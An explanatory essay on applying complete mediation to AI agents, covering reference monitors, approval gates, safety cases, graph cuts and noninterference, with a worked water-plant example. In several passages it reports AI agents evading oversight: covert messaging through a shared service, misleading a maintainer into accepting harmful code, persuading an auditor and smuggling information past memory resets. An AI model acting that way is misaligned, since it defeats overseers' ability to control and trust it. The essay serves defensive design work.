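# Complete mediation of every path from AI output to real-world effect

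## What complete mediation means and why separated AI systems need it

Complete mediation is a computer security principle that requires a system to check authority on every access to a protected resource. It grew out of the shared computers of the 1970s, whose users had different rights. Engineers now apply it to AI systems that can act, such as language models that use software tools to send messages, change databases, make payments or run commands.

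Some developers split such a system into a model, which reasons and proposes actions but cannot carry them out, and an executor, which carries out the approved ones. A gate between them reviews each proposal and allows, refuses or holds it. This design, called a separation architecture, gives no protection if the model's output can change the world by a route that bypasses the gate. A developer who relies on separation therefore has to show, in a form that outsiders can examine, that no such route exists or that any that remain carry little risk.

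### The principle and the reference monitor

The classic statement of complete mediation is in Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which lists it as one of eight design principles for protection mechanisms: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They argued that the principle covers start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation. It requires a foolproof way of identifying where each request comes from. It also gives reason to be wary of saving time by reusing the results of earlier checks, because a system that does this will go wrong when someone's authority changes unless it updates the stored results. Saltzer and Schroeder pictured protection as a wall around each object, with a door in the wall and a guard at the door.

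Three years earlier, a panel working for the US Air Force had set out the requirements for such a guard. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) dealt with computers that held classified files and served users with different clearances, any one of whom might be hostile and able to write programs. It proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every reference a program makes, whether to data, a device or another program, against a list of what the program's user may do. The monitor must always be invoked, be tamperproof, and be small enough to analyse and test completely, a property now usually called verifiability.

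A guarded storeroom shows what each property is for. Suppose a hospital keeps its controlled drugs in a room where a guard at the door checks every visitor against a list. If porters can also get in through an unwatched delivery hatch, or staff prop the door open one day for a locksmith, the check is not always invoked, and people can get in unchecked however careful the guard is. If the hatch is bricked up but the list is left where any visitor can add a name, the check is not tamperproof, and the guard can let the wrong people in even though he stops everyone. If his rulebook runs to several thousand pages, full of exceptions to exceptions, he may well apply it correctly, but no inspector can confirm that he does. The hospital then has no good reason to call the store secure, even if nothing has gone missing so far.

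Anderson applied the same standard to a real system, the HIS 635 computer running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which is a kind of reference monitoring. But a program had to call the operating system to read or write files, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check suspended, so the check was not always invoked. If the operating system itself is counted as the checking mechanism, that mechanism had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyze completely. It was not tamperproof either, since several teams had already broken in. Anderson reached a similar conclusion about every other commercial system of the day.

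If the check has to be suspended for some group of programs, the study says, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must meet the other two requirements themselves. That apparatus is now called the trusted computing base, meaning all the components whose failure would break the security claim. "Trusted" means that the claim depends on these components, whether or not they deserve trust. Every exemption from the check makes the base larger and harder to verify. For AI agents, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) includes the host operating system, the isolation mechanisms, the policy and the reference monitor in the base, and insists that security must not rest solely on the model's good behaviour. It also allows the monitor to consist of several enforcement points, provided that together they catch all security-relevant actions before execution and cannot be bypassed.

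A secure system needs other measures even if its reference monitor is perfect. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (Anderson, 1972) puts the monitor at the centre of a secure system and surrounds it with other mechanisms, such as the one that records who is authorised to do what. The concept also assumes that users are reliably identified, the machine is physically protected, communication lines are protected and the hardware works. A modern argument for complete mediation makes the same assumptions and has to state them.

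### A separation architecture, step by step

Most agents in use today fall well short of this standard. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for counterparts to 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks in current agents, chiefly coding agents. Only 11 had carried over with their protection intact, and 65 were missing. Rules written into the model's instructions met none of the three requirements for a reference monitor, because the model takes in its rules, the user's request and the contents of files as one stream of text, and whether a rule holds depends on what the model then does. Access checks built into software fared better, but in the agents tested they sat in individual tools, so a change refused by one tool might still be possible through another.

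A separation architecture moves the check out of the model. In *Sovereign Agentic Loops*, He and Yu (2026) describe a fairly typical one that they built to manage cloud servers.

1. The model receives a goal and a view of the system in which placeholders replace real names and addresses. It returns a structured proposal, for instance to shut down a certain server, with a written justification such as "memory exhaustion".
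2. The gate compares the proposal with fixed policies, using the true state of the system, which the model never sees. It also compares the justification with current measurements. A proposal to shut down a server because of high load fails if the load is in fact low.
3. If both checks pass, the executor translates the placeholders back into real names and performs the action, with credentials that expire when the action is complete. If either check fails, or cannot be completed, nothing happens.
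4. The system adds the proposal, the decision and the action to a log in which each entry is cryptographically linked to the one before.

Let *i* be the proposal, *s* the true state and *P* the policies. The gate computes a function E(*i*, *s*, *P*) that equals 1 or 0, and the executor acts only if it equals 1. Other designs follow the same order of proposal, review and execution but differ in the details. Some, such as *Parallax* (2026), put more weight on confining the model.

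He and Yu prove that every executed action in their architecture has the gate's approval. The proof assumes what they call closed execution, meaning that all changes to the system's state go through the executor. They support this assumption in practice by keeping every credential that can change anything on the gate's side of the boundary, and they state that their guarantees do not extend to systems with execution pathways outside that boundary. The proof therefore assumes complete mediation. A design that connects the three components does not make this assumption true, so somebody has to establish it separately for each deployment.

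### Reaching the gate and being judged well

Complete mediation concerns only whether everything that could cause a protected effect (a change in the world that must not happen without review) reaches the gate, not whether the gate then decides well. Discussions of AI gates often confuse these two questions, and it is easy to mistake evidence about one for evidence about the other.

He and Yu tested their gate on 10,000 proposals for simulated cloud operations, of which 2,500 were unsafe. The policy rules stopped 2,325 of the unsafe proposals, and the comparison with current measurements stopped the other 175. The gate typically took about 12 milliseconds per proposal. It judged every unsafe proposal correctly, but He and Yu had submitted all of them to the gate themselves, so the test could not detect changes made without a proposal.

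A monitor can also have complete reach and still make wrong decisions. *Kairos* (2026) describes a monitor that sits where an agent's inputs and outputs cross the host machine and examines every event in both directions, so its reach is as complete as the design can make it. But whether an effect is authorised often depends on where information came from, which the monitor can only estimate, and on what the user wanted, which nobody can fully specify in advance. A monitor that can only allow or refuse effects will therefore make mistakes, either by refusing legitimate work or by letting attacks through. The *Kairos* monitor holds doubtful effects for a later decision, which improves its judgement but doesn't change its reach.

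*From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a security company, specifies in detail how to tie an approval to one exact action, so that nobody can alter the action afterwards or use the approval twice. In 100 trials with 32 simultaneous attempts to use a single approval, exactly one attempt succeeded each time. The paper nevertheless lists complete mediation among the things its specification does not establish. It treats whether every path to a protected effect passes through the approval gate as a property of the deployment, so the same gate may cover every path in one company's network and be easy to bypass in another's.

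The clearest separation is mathematical. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, require an agent to attach to each request a formal proof that the action respects an agreed contract. A program checks the proof and only then performs the action. Their guarantee of safety in the world needs several assumptions, two of which correspond to the two questions. Adequacy is about the rules. Let *w* be the state of the world and *s* the system's records of it, let ρ(*w*, *s*) mean that the records describe the world correctly, and let C(*s*) mean that the records satisfy the contract. Adequacy then requires, for every *w* and *s*,

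ρ(*w*, *s*) ∧ C(*s*) ⟹ Safe(*w*).

In words, whenever the records are accurate and comply with the contract, the world is safe. Isolation requires that the agent affect the system only through requests that the checking program selects. Nothing else the agent does, whether through files, network connections, shared memory or messages to other processes, may change the world, the records or a running operation.

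Neither assumption implies the other. A contract that caps spending but doesn't protect a confidential file is inadequate, because even a perfectly isolated agent could disclose the file with a valid proof. And even a flawless contract gives little protection if the agent can also send e-mail without providing a proof.

Ciliberto and colleagues note that isolation is sufficient for their result but not necessary. An agent may keep direct access to a service if the analysis covers every effect the agent could cause through that access and all of those effects are acceptable. Such access is a residual path, meaning a path that the developer knows about and leaves open after bounding its risk or openly accepting it.

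### What a safety case is

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Safety cases are well established in aviation and nuclear power, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposed that companies and regulators use them for the most capable AI systems. According to the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a safety case consists of a precise claim about what "safe" means, evidence, and an argument that links the two. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) applies to AI a definition from safety engineering in which a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment", so a case written for one deployment does not automatically carry over to the next.

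For complete mediation, the claim might be that nothing the model produces can change a company's customer database without approval by the gate. The argument could be that only the executor holds credentials for the database, that the model's process has no network connection to it, and that no other program with write access takes instructions from the model's output. The evidence would be an inventory of credentials, the network configuration and a record of what each program reads. The argument is needed to explain why this evidence supports the claim. A reviewer then looks for defeaters, which are specific reasons why the claim might be false. For example, a nightly job might restore the database from backup files in a folder where the model can write. Whoever makes the case must answer that objection or withdraw the claim.

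Complete mediation is hard to demonstrate because it is a negative claim, that no path avoids the check. Saltzer and Schroeder noted that preventing all unauthorised use means showing that "every possible threat has been anticipated", and that flaws which open unwanted paths go unnoticed in normal use because normal users do not try them. A team can find flaws by attacking the system, but in Anderson's view a failed attack leaves the system's security unknown. Support for the claim therefore has to come largely from argument, which has to start from an account of the paths.

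### Paths that the usual diagram omits

A path is a chain of causes, through software, hardware or people, leading from something the model produces to a protected effect. A bypass path is one that passes through no gate. The standard diagram of a separation architecture shows a single path, from model to gate to executor, and omits three kinds of path.

A side channel lets information leave the model through something that nobody designed as an output, such as the timing of its responses or its use of memory. A side channel used on purpose is called a covert channel. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that every mechanism shared between users is a potential information path between them. In *AI Safety*, Lu and Bengio (2026) recount an incident in which AI agents that were supposed to work separately used a shared service for installing software as a message board.

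Downstream software takes in the model's output after the gate has released it. For example, the gate may pass a weekly sales summary as harmless text, and a purchasing program may then read the figures and order stock. Nobody reviews the order because nobody proposed it. Controlling information after its release is an old problem. In 1975, few computer systems attempted it, and those that did were incomplete. One of them, ADEPT, tracked the secrecy level of everything that went into a file and gave the file the highest of those levels.

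People are the remaining kind of path. A manager who follows the model's advice acts with her own authority and credentials, without involving the executor. The model can also pressure people. In one evaluation that Lu and Bengio describe, an agent sent misleading messages urging a software project's human maintainer to accept harmful code. Saltzer and Schroeder's example of restricting information after someone receives it was a client who gives income details to a tax adviser and wants to be sure that the details do not reach a firm that compiles mailing lists. The usual remedy for paper documents was a label such as "Top Secret", which gives notice of the restriction but relies on readers to comply under threat of penalties.

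## Defining outputs, effects and the gate so that the claim can be checked

A developer can make the claim "everything the AI produces is reviewed" true of almost any system by choosing convenient definitions. The claim can be checked only after its author defines what counts as an output, which effects are protected, what counts as review, and what period the claim covers.

An invented water-treatment plant shows how much these choices matter. A language model, M, calculates how much chlorine to add. It sends dose commands to a gate, G, which passes the ones it approves to the dosing controller, C. C runs the pump that sets the dose in the water, W. M also writes a daily report, R, for the operator, O, who can enter a new dose at C or open a manual valve, V, that lets chlorine directly into the water. M keeps the maintenance schedule in a file, S. A program, P, reads S and sends dose changes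 to C, for example when a filter is out of service. The plant's manager believes that M cannot affect the water without review, because every command it sends goes through G.

### Four choices

If "output" means only a dose command, the manager's claim is true but worthless. A better definition starts from the processes involved rather than the type of message. Ciliberto and colleagues define the agent as the model, the code that drives it, and any process these start. Anything those processes write, send or change is then an output, including the report and the schedule file. If an outside company runs the model, the prompts that the surrounding code sends it are also outputs, because they give the company what the agent has observed even if every tool call passes a gate. The timing of M's responses is an output too, though it needs its own methods.

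The protected effect should be a change in the world rather than in a record of it. At the plant, this means the chlorine in the water, which may differ from the dose C has logged. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of a trading agent that must never disclose its portfolio publicly. That rule covers anything the public can read, whether or not it appears in the agent's list of published posts. The author must also say whether every change in the dose is protected or only a change that takes it outside a safe range, because the two claims need different arguments. A two-minute spike in the dose while the pump changes speed is also an effect, even if the readings before and after it are normal.

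Review can mean at least three things. Suppose that at two in the morning, when nobody is at the desk, M sends a command to raise the dose. If review means that someone observes the command, the dose rises and the supervisor reads about it later. If it means that someone can block the command, the dose rises after a hold of, for example, ten minutes. The dose stays the same only if review means that a person or program must approve the command first.

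Real designs mix these meanings. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) describes a system that can intervene at seven points in an agent's work, from forming a plan to writing the audit record. It can allow, refuse, pause, modify, defer or roll back an action, escalate it to a human, or narrow the agent's powers. Rollback happens after the effect, so it cannot support a claim that no protected effect occurs without prior approval, and it cannot undo an effect such as people drinking chlorine. Tallam argues from the structure of the design that its mediation is complete, but does not prove it formally. The architecture governs only what an agent does and excludes what the model says, so the report to the operator would be outside its scope.

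The choice of meaning also shows how mediation differs from enforcement. Mediation means that an attempt reaches the gate, and enforcement means that the gate's decision determines what happens. A log that captures every command provides complete mediation without enforcement, while a gate whose refusals always hold provides enforcement even if P's commands never reach it, in which case mediation is incomplete. Formal proofs tend to cover enforcement and assume mediation. Ciliberto and colleagues point this out about *Alignment Contracts*, a 2026 paper by David and others. Its machine-checked theorem shows that the events recorded by a monitor comply with a contract, but applying the theorem requires complete mediation and correct recording, which the machine-checked part does not establish.

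The period matters because effects can outlast the model. If M writes a schedule in March for work in June, and the plant retires M in April, a claim about the time M is running does not cover June. The guarantee in Ciliberto and colleagues likewise ends when the contract between the parties closes, but they show how to make one protection last longer. In their example, an agent may order payments up to a budget, and a merchant may charge the account after the contract has closed. The gate records the full limit of each payment in a ledger before the instruction goes out, so late charges already fall within the budget. This works as long as nobody can issue new instructions and the payment provider respects the limits. The plant can more simply delete or review M's schedule entries when it retires M.

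The manager's claim might now read as follows. From the day the plant connects M until it has deleted or reviewed everything M wrote, no output of M, or of any process running for M, changes the chlorine dose unless a listed checkpoint approved that change beforehand. One unapproved dose change in June that is traced to the March schedule would refute the claim.

### The claim as a cut in a graph

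To test the claim, an engineer can draw each component as a node, with an arrow wherever one component can influence another. Finding all the arrows is a large task in practice, but here they are given in the description of the plant. The claim requires every directed path from M to W to contain at least one node in K, the set of checkpoints. A computer can check this quickly, even for a very large graph, by deleting the nodes in K and looking for any remaining path from M to W.

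The plant has four paths.

| Path | Gate at G only | Check at C only | Checks at C and V |
|---|---|---|---|
| M–G–C–W | covered | covered | covered |
| M–R–O–C–W | open | covered | covered |
| M–R–O–V–W | open | open | covered |
| M–S–P–C–W | open | covered | covered |

The manager's gate covers one of the four paths. Moving the check to the dosing controller covers three, because commands from the operator and the scheduling program also go through that controller. The manual valve still needs its own check.

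The plant needs at least two checkpoints, because the paths M–G–C–W and M–R–O–V–W share only M and W, and no single checkpoint between those ends can lie on both. Two are enough, since every path enters W through C or V. A theorem that Karl Menger proved in 1927 extends this reasoning to any finite graph in which no arrow leads straight from start to finish. The smallest number of intermediate nodes that cuts every path equals the largest number of paths that share no intermediate node. In a graph with thousands of nodes, nobody can find this minimum by looking, but an analyst can prove that it is *k* by presenting *k* checkpoints that together cut every path, along with *k* paths that share no intermediate node.

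The theorem gives the number of checkpoints but not where to put them. At the plant, C can be paired with the valve V, the operator O, or the report R, and each pair cuts all four paths. Some pairs are much better than others. Someone who reviews the report has to guess what the operator will do after reading it, whereas a check at the valve applies to the act itself. Counting the operator as a checkpoint takes no effort and changes nothing unless the plant can show that he assesses M's advice before acting on it. A loose definition of review does the most damage here, because almost any path that runs through a person can then count as reviewed.

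*Automating Security Mediation Placement* (King, Jha and colleagues, 2010) presents a tool that automates the search for checkpoints inside Java programs. The tool represents a program as a graph and suggests placing checks at minimum cuts. It analysed programs of 20,000 lines in under 100 seconds and reduced the number of places a programmer had to consider by 90 per cent. Its suggestions resembled those of expert programmers 80 per cent of the time. Programmers can also add their own requirements, which the plant's engineers could use to rule out R as a checkpoint.

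A check at C protects the water from M and everyone else. Ciliberto and colleagues call this custody, meaning complete mediation applied to a resource instead of to an agent. However, the operator's own commands must also wait for approval, and in an emergency that delay could do harm. Once C has a check, the gate at G adds nothing to the cut. The gate may still be worth keeping because, like He and Yu's gate, it has access to the model's reasons for a command, whereas the check at C receives only a number.

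A check "at C" must also examine everything that passes through C. If it inspects commands from G and from the operator's console but not those arriving through a service port that P uses, the path through the schedule file stays open, even though the drawing shows a check on it. The engineer should draw the service port as a separate node so that the search finds the open path.

### "Only through the gate" as a property of behaviour

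If the drawing is missing an arrow, the plant can be unprotected even though the graph argument is valid. A stronger form of the claim concerns how the system behaves. If we take a history of everything that happened, remove whatever M did that never went through the gate, and run the system again, the dose must be the same.

Goguen and Meseguer introduced this idea, called noninterference, in 1982. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, formulates it for a machine with states, actions and outputs. Each action *a* belongs to a domain, dom(*a*), such as M or G. A sequence of actions α takes the machine from its initial state *s*₀ to the state run(*s*₀, α), and output(*s*, *a*) is the result of performing *a* in state *s*. A policy is a relation ⇝ between domains, where *u* ⇝ *v* means that *u* may influence *v*. Every domain may influence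 itself.

The function purge(α, *v*) deletes from α all actions by domains that may not influence *v*. With ε for the empty sequence, its definition is

purge(ε, *v*) = ε

purge(*a*·α, *v*) = *a*·purge(α, *v*) if dom(*a*) ⇝ *v*, and purge(α, *v*) otherwise.

The machine is secure if, for every sequence α and action *a*,

output(run(*s*₀, α), *a*) = output(run(*s*₀, purge(α, dom(*a*))), *a*).

In words, whoever performs *a* gets the same result as if the forbidden domains had never done anything.

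The definition suits secrecy levels, but it fails for a gate. The natural policy for a gate is M ⇝ G and G ⇝ W, without M ⇝ W. Because M may not influence W, the purge removes everything M did, including the proposals that G approved, so the definition requires a dose that never depends on M. Adding M ⇝ W to the policy would be no better, since M could then act on the water directly. The relation is intransitive because M may influence G and G may influence W, but M may influence W only through G. Rushby's main example has the same structure. An encryption device receives readable messages on one side and sends them to a network on the other, and the only permitted routes between the sides are the encryption unit and a bypass for message headers.

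The solution, which Rushby takes from Haigh and Young, is to keep an action by M if a permitted go-between acts after it. The function sources(α, *u*) collects the domains that could have passed something on to *u* in the course of α, directly or through a chain of others:

sources(ε, *u*) = {*u*}

sources(*a*·α, *u*) = sources(α, *u*) ∪ {dom(*a*)} if dom(*a*) ⇝ *v* for some *v* in sources(α, *u*), and sources(α, *u*) otherwise.

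The intransitive purge keeps the actions of those domains:

ipurge(ε, *u*) = ε

ipurge(*a*·α, *u*) = *a*·ipurge(α, *u*) if dom(*a*) is in sources(*a*·α, *u*), and ipurge(α, *u*) otherwise.

Security is defined as before, with ipurge in place of purge.

Suppose M proposes a dose (*m*₁), G acts on the proposal (*g*), and M then makes another proposal (*m*₂). The ipurge function works backwards from the end of this sequence. It removes *m*₂ because M may not influence W directly and G does not act afterwards. It keeps *g* because G ⇝ W, and *m*₁ because M ⇝ G and G acted later. So ipurge(*m*₁*gm*₂, W) = *m*₁*g*, whereas the ordinary purge would leave only *g*. The dose may therefore depend on the proposal G acted on, but it must be the same whether or not M made the later one.

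A gate that approves everything passes this test, because the definition covers only mediation. Rushby notes in a footnote that specifying what the components in the middle must do is a separate problem.

Noninterference also gives the graph's arrows an exact meaning when they are treated as the policy. The report and the schedule file do nothing by themselves, so they are represented by arrows, M ⇝ O for the report and M ⇝ P for the schedule file. If the system is secure for this policy, M's actions can affect the dose only through a chain of later actions that follows the arrows. If C and V together cut the graph, every such chain includes an action by C or V.

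Nobody can try every possible sequence of actions, and a single log cannot settle the matter either, because the definition compares two runs. Rushby therefore proved a theorem, which he also checked by machine, that reduces security to three conditions on single steps:

- The output of an action depends only on what the acting domain can see.
- When an action changes what *u* can see, the change depends only on what *u* and the acting domain could see beforehand.
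- An action by a domain that may not influence *u* changes nothing that *u* can see.

For a system that controls access to named stores of data, an auditor can apply this by listing which domains can write to each store and which can read it. Whenever *u* can write to a store that *v* can read, the policy must contain *u* ⇝ *v*. At the plant, M can write to the schedule file and P can read it. If the manager's policy contained only M ⇝ G, G ⇝ C and C ⇝ W, comparing it with the list would show that M ⇝ P was missing, even if nobody had suspected the file. The result depends on the list being complete and on the system confining each domain to its listed access. Rushby calls the conditions for this confinement the Reference Monitor Assumptions.

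His version also keeps the access list fixed. He notes that Bell and La Padula's influential earlier model did not treat its own access table as data that needed protection, and that two of the operations published with it let information leak. When permissions can change while the system runs, even the right definition is uncertain, and *Dynamic Intransitive Noninterference Revisited (2016)* finds several candidates. The plant can avoid this difficulty by fixing the policy for the period of the claim and redoing the argument whenever someone changes the policy.

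The intransitive purge also has a subtler weakness. Suppose the plant has two models, M₁ and M₂, each with its own gate, and both gates lead to W. Each model makes a proposal, and then the gates act one after the other. Each gate receives only its own model's proposal, so neither can detect which came first. But ipurge keeps all four actions in their original order, so the definition permits the dose to depend on the order of the proposals, although no gate could have reviewed that information or passed it on. Van der Meyden argues that the definition admits flows that contradict the intuition behind it. *A comparison of semantic models for intransitive noninterference* (van der Meyden, 2007) compares stricter alternatives, including TA-security, under which a domain can pass on only what it was itself permitted to learn. Under TA-security, the two orders must produce the same dose. A case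 for several models with separate gates should use this stricter definition.

### A guarantee that holds for every agent

Noninterference concerns who influences what. Ciliberto and colleagues use it as one step toward a theorem about outcomes. They call their proof-checking gate the Airlock.

Each tool comes with a model of what it can do. Let D(*i*, *s*, *s*′) mean that, according to this model, a call with input *i* that starts when the system's records are in state *s* may pass through state *s*′. Let C(*s*) mean that the records comply with the contract. For every compliant state *s* that fits what the agent can see, the agent must prove that

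∃*s*′ D(*i*, *s*, *s*′) and ∀*s*′ (D(*i*, *s*, *s*′) ⟹ C(*s*′)).

Every state the model allows must comply, including the states halfway through a call. At least one *s*′ must also exist. Otherwise, a call that the model does not cover would pass automatically, because "every possible state complies" is true when there are no possible states.

The theorem then guarantees that the world is safe at every instant from the start of the contract until it closes. This holds for every agent, including a hostile one, and every sequence of requests and attempted proofs. The theorem covers one agent under one contract. Ciliberto and colleagues have checked their proofs by machine but leave practical trials to later work.

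It rests on seven assumptions, none of which concerns the agent's intentions. The program that checks proofs must be sound. The Airlock must run as specified, so that each approval leads to exactly the call that the proof was about, at most once, and before the information used in the proof is too old. The Airlock's control routine, which runs between calls, must start the contract in a compliant state and keep it compliant. Adequacy requires that accurate, compliant records imply a safe world. The remaining assumptions are coverage, fidelity and isolation, and complete mediation depends mostly on these three.

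Coverage means that a tool's model leaves out nothing that can really happen. If E(*i*, *s*, *s*′) means that a call can actually reach *s*′, then for every call within the model's scope

E(*i*, *s*, *s*′) ⟹ D(*i*, *s*, *s*′).

The model must include everything that happens, including changes that other people or services make while the tool is running. It may also include things that never happen, although this rules out some useful actions.

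Fidelity means that the records stay correct. As before, let ρ(*w*, *s*) mean that the records *s* describe the world *w* correctly. This must hold when the contract starts. If it holds when a permitted call begins, then ρ(*w*′, *s*′) must also hold for every state *w*′ of the world and *s*′ of the records that can occur together during the call.

Isolation extends the result to every agent. Without it, E would have to include whatever else a particular agent might do while a tool was running, and engineers would need a new analysis for each agent. Ciliberto and colleagues compare a normal run with a reference run, which has the same tool, input and surroundings but none of the agent's processes. Under isolation, the agent can influence a call only through its request, which is fixed when the call begins, so every outcome possible in the normal run is also possible in the reference run. Engineers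 can therefore establish coverage and fidelity once, with no agent in the system, and the results still apply after someone replaces the agent.

The proof of this step is a noninterference argument with two conditions on single steps. A step by the agent must leave the protected parts unchanged, and any change that something else makes to those parts must be equally possible whatever the agent is computing. The proof does not need intransitive noninterference, because the agent has no permitted influence during a call and its influence enters only with the request at the gate.

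The plant's schedule file violates isolation because M can use it to change what P does without making a request. For the manual valve, suppose the safe limit is 4 milligrams of chlorine per litre and the pump is supplying 3.5. After reading M's report, the operator opens the valve and adds 2 more, which exceeds the limit. Ciliberto and colleagues show how an action outside the gate breaks one assumption or another. Their analysis also applies to the valve, because it depends on the change itself and not on who made it.

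- If the records describe the valve as shut and do not change when it opens, they are now false, and fidelity fails.
- If a meter on the valve updates the records, they show a breach. Coverage fails if the tool models left the valve out. If the models include it, no agent can prove that a call is safe while the valve might open, so the Airlock refuses every request, and its own control routine cannot guarantee compliance either.
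- If the contract mentions only the pump, the records can be accurate and compliant while the water contains 5.5 milligrams per litre, and adequacy fails.

Better modelling will not solve this, but a change to the plant can. Suppose engineers fit a mechanical restrictor that limits the valve to 1 milligram per litre and set the contract's limit for the pump at 3. Let *p* and *v* be the actual doses from the pump and the valve, and *r* the recorded upper limit on the pump's dose. Fidelity now requires *p* ≤ *r* and *v* ≤ 1, the contract requires *r* ≤ 3, and therefore

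*p* + *v* ≤ *r* + 1 ≤ 4.

The arithmetic is certain, but someone has to inspect the restrictor from time to time, because fidelity now depends on it.

Even then, M could persuade the operator to add up to 1 milligram per litre without approval from any checkpoint. The dose would never exceed the safe limit, but the claim that M cannot change the dose without approval would still be false.

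## Listing every path from the model to an effect

The water plant's graph was easy to check because the plant's description supplied every arrow, but in a real system somebody has to find them.

The inventory of paths is the weakest step in the argument because omissions are harder to notice than false entries. An engineer who tries to close a path that does not exist will soon find the mistake, but when an analyst leaves out a real path, no check fails and the list looks complete. There is no direct test for completeness, so a developer can only search in several different ways and see how much each search adds.

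### Forward from outputs, backward from effects

In a hypothetical online shop, a language model handles customers' complaints. The protected effect is money leaving the shop's bank account, and a gate reviews every refund the model proposes.

To work forward, an analyst lists everything the model's processes can write, send or change. She then finds every program and person that receives each item, and does the same for whatever they produce, until each chain reaches the bank account or ends. The shop's model writes refund proposals, replies to customers, orders for replacement parcels, and a label for each complaint, such as "charged twice". The proposals go to the gate. The labels go to the support team's screen and to a nightly billing program that refunds any order labelled "charged twice". Nobody at the shop thinks of a label as a payment instruction, so a review of the refund system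 alone would probably miss this path.

Tracing paths forward from the model's outputs gets difficult when an output has many readers or unknown ones. A reply to a customer may end up in a bank's dispute process or be read by another company's AI agent. The analyst cannot follow every copy, so she has to decide where to stop. She may also miss a program that was not running when she looked, such as one that closes the accounts once a year. She can start only from outputs she recognises as outputs, so she usually misses side channels.

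The analyst works backward from the bank account, asking what can take money out of it. Most withdrawals require a credential, meaning a password, key or signed authority that the bank accepts, and the bank can supply a list of these. Suppose the list has three entries: a key in the shop's payment service, the finance manager's login, and a direct-debit mandate for a delivery company. For each one, the analyst asks who or what holds it, what information the holder acts on, and where that information comes from.

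The payment service takes instructions from the gate, from the billing program, and from a web page where support staff enter urgent refunds. The finance manager makes payments based on a spreadsheet of disputed orders, which a program compiles from the model's labels. The delivery company charges for each parcel, so every replacement the model sends also takes money out of the account. An analyst tracing paths forward from the model would have followed the parcel to the warehouse and might well have stopped there, missing the delivery charge.

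Tracing paths backward from an effect is usually easier to finish, because a bank account has fewer credentials than a model's text has readers. But it relies on the list of credentials, and if someone has copied the payment key into a second program, the bank's list still shows one key. The list also doesn't cover effects that need no credential, such as opening the manual valve at the water plant. Tracing backward also covers only the effects that someone chose to protect. If the shop forgot to include the disclosure of customers' addresses, its analyst won't look for paths to it.

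Both procedures follow one chain at a time, so they can miss harms that arise from a combination of individually harmless steps. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a calendar agent with three tools, which list events, change an event and send an e-mail. A user books a medical appointment that clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and e-mails a colleague an explanation that mentions the appointment. Every tool works correctly. An inventory with one entry per tool would not show the problem, because the harm lies in the flow of information from the calendar to the e-mail.

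Listing every sequence of tool calls soon becomes impractical. Three tools allow 363 different sequences of one to five calls, and twenty tools allow about 3.4 million. Doshi and colleagues therefore wrote rules about data flows, for instance that an e-mail must leave out anything private to people other than its recipient. They then built a small formal model of the agent and checked it with Alloy, a program that searches every possible run of a model up to a fixed length. Alloy quickly found runs that leaked private data, but found none once the rules were added. This result holds only for the tools as the model describes them, so a tool with an undocumented function could still open a path.

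### Hazard analysis with people as controllers

System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, is a method of hazard analysis that engineers use in aviation and other high-risk industries. It also works back from unwanted outcomes, but it treats the system as a set of controllers that give commands and receive feedback. A controller can be a person, a team, a program or an AI agent. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, describes four stages:

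1. The analyst defines the losses that the people concerned will not accept, and the hazards, which are states of the system that can lead to those losses.
2. She draws the controllers, the commands they give and the feedback they get.
3. For each command, she asks whether a hazard could follow if the controller fails to give it, gives it, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or applies it for the wrong length of time.
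4. For each unsafe command, she works out how it could come about.

Suppose a supervisor at the shop is allowed to cancel any refund in the billing program's nightly batch. He gets the list at nine in the morning, three hours after the bank makes the payments, so he is too late to stop them. A graph would still show him as a checkpoint on that path, and we find the problem only by asking about timing.

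Mylius applied STPA to an AI agent that does research inside an AI company, where the outcome to prevent was the loss of confidential code. In one scenario, the agent persuades a human auditor to pass work that the auditor would otherwise have found highly suspicious. This has a technical cause, since the agent's text reaches the auditor, and a human one, since the auditor can be persuaded. In another, the security team detects an attempted leak but delays the shutdown because of pressure to finish important research. A graph would probably show the auditor and the security team as checkpoints, and the analysis explains how each could fail. Mylius does not claim that only STPA could have found these scenarios.

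*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out that a loss can occur even when every component in a control loop works properly. Many older methods look for a failed part. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues considered several of these, including fault trees, in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) and decided against them partly for that reason. Their own STPA of a coding agent inside an AI company has three controllers: a safety and security team, a software engineer and the agent. In one scenario, which resembles the supervisor's problem at the shop, the team shuts the agent down only after the damage is done, because the alert arrived late or the decision took too long.

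Carlucci and colleagues also examined what AI companies publish about their safeguards and found no named party responsible for the policy behind four kinds of control, including sandboxes and lists of permitted commands. This matters for an inventory because anyone who can edit the list of permitted commands can open a path without changing the gate.

The main weakness of STPA is that it depends on the drawing made in the second stage. In another of Mylius's scenarios, the agent uses files it is allowed to edit to carry information from one task to the next, even though the system resets its memory in between. Mylius found this scenario by asking the four questions about the agent's requests to the file store, which were already in the drawing. If the drawing had left out the file store, nobody would have asked those questions. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that different analysts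 would probably identify different hazards, and call their results "exploratory rather than exhaustive".

Carlucci and colleagues also used the Functional Resonance Analysis Method to look for gradual change. It examines how ordinary variations in people's work can add up to a hazard even when no control has failed. At the coding company, exceptions to permissions might accumulate while the code grows faster than the time reviewers have to check it. The agent's code, including its tests, also becomes part of the codebase that reviewers use to judge its later work. The model's output can therefore affect the standard that the gate applies, and this path would be easy to leave off a diagram. They worked from public documents and did not confirm that any of this happens in practice.

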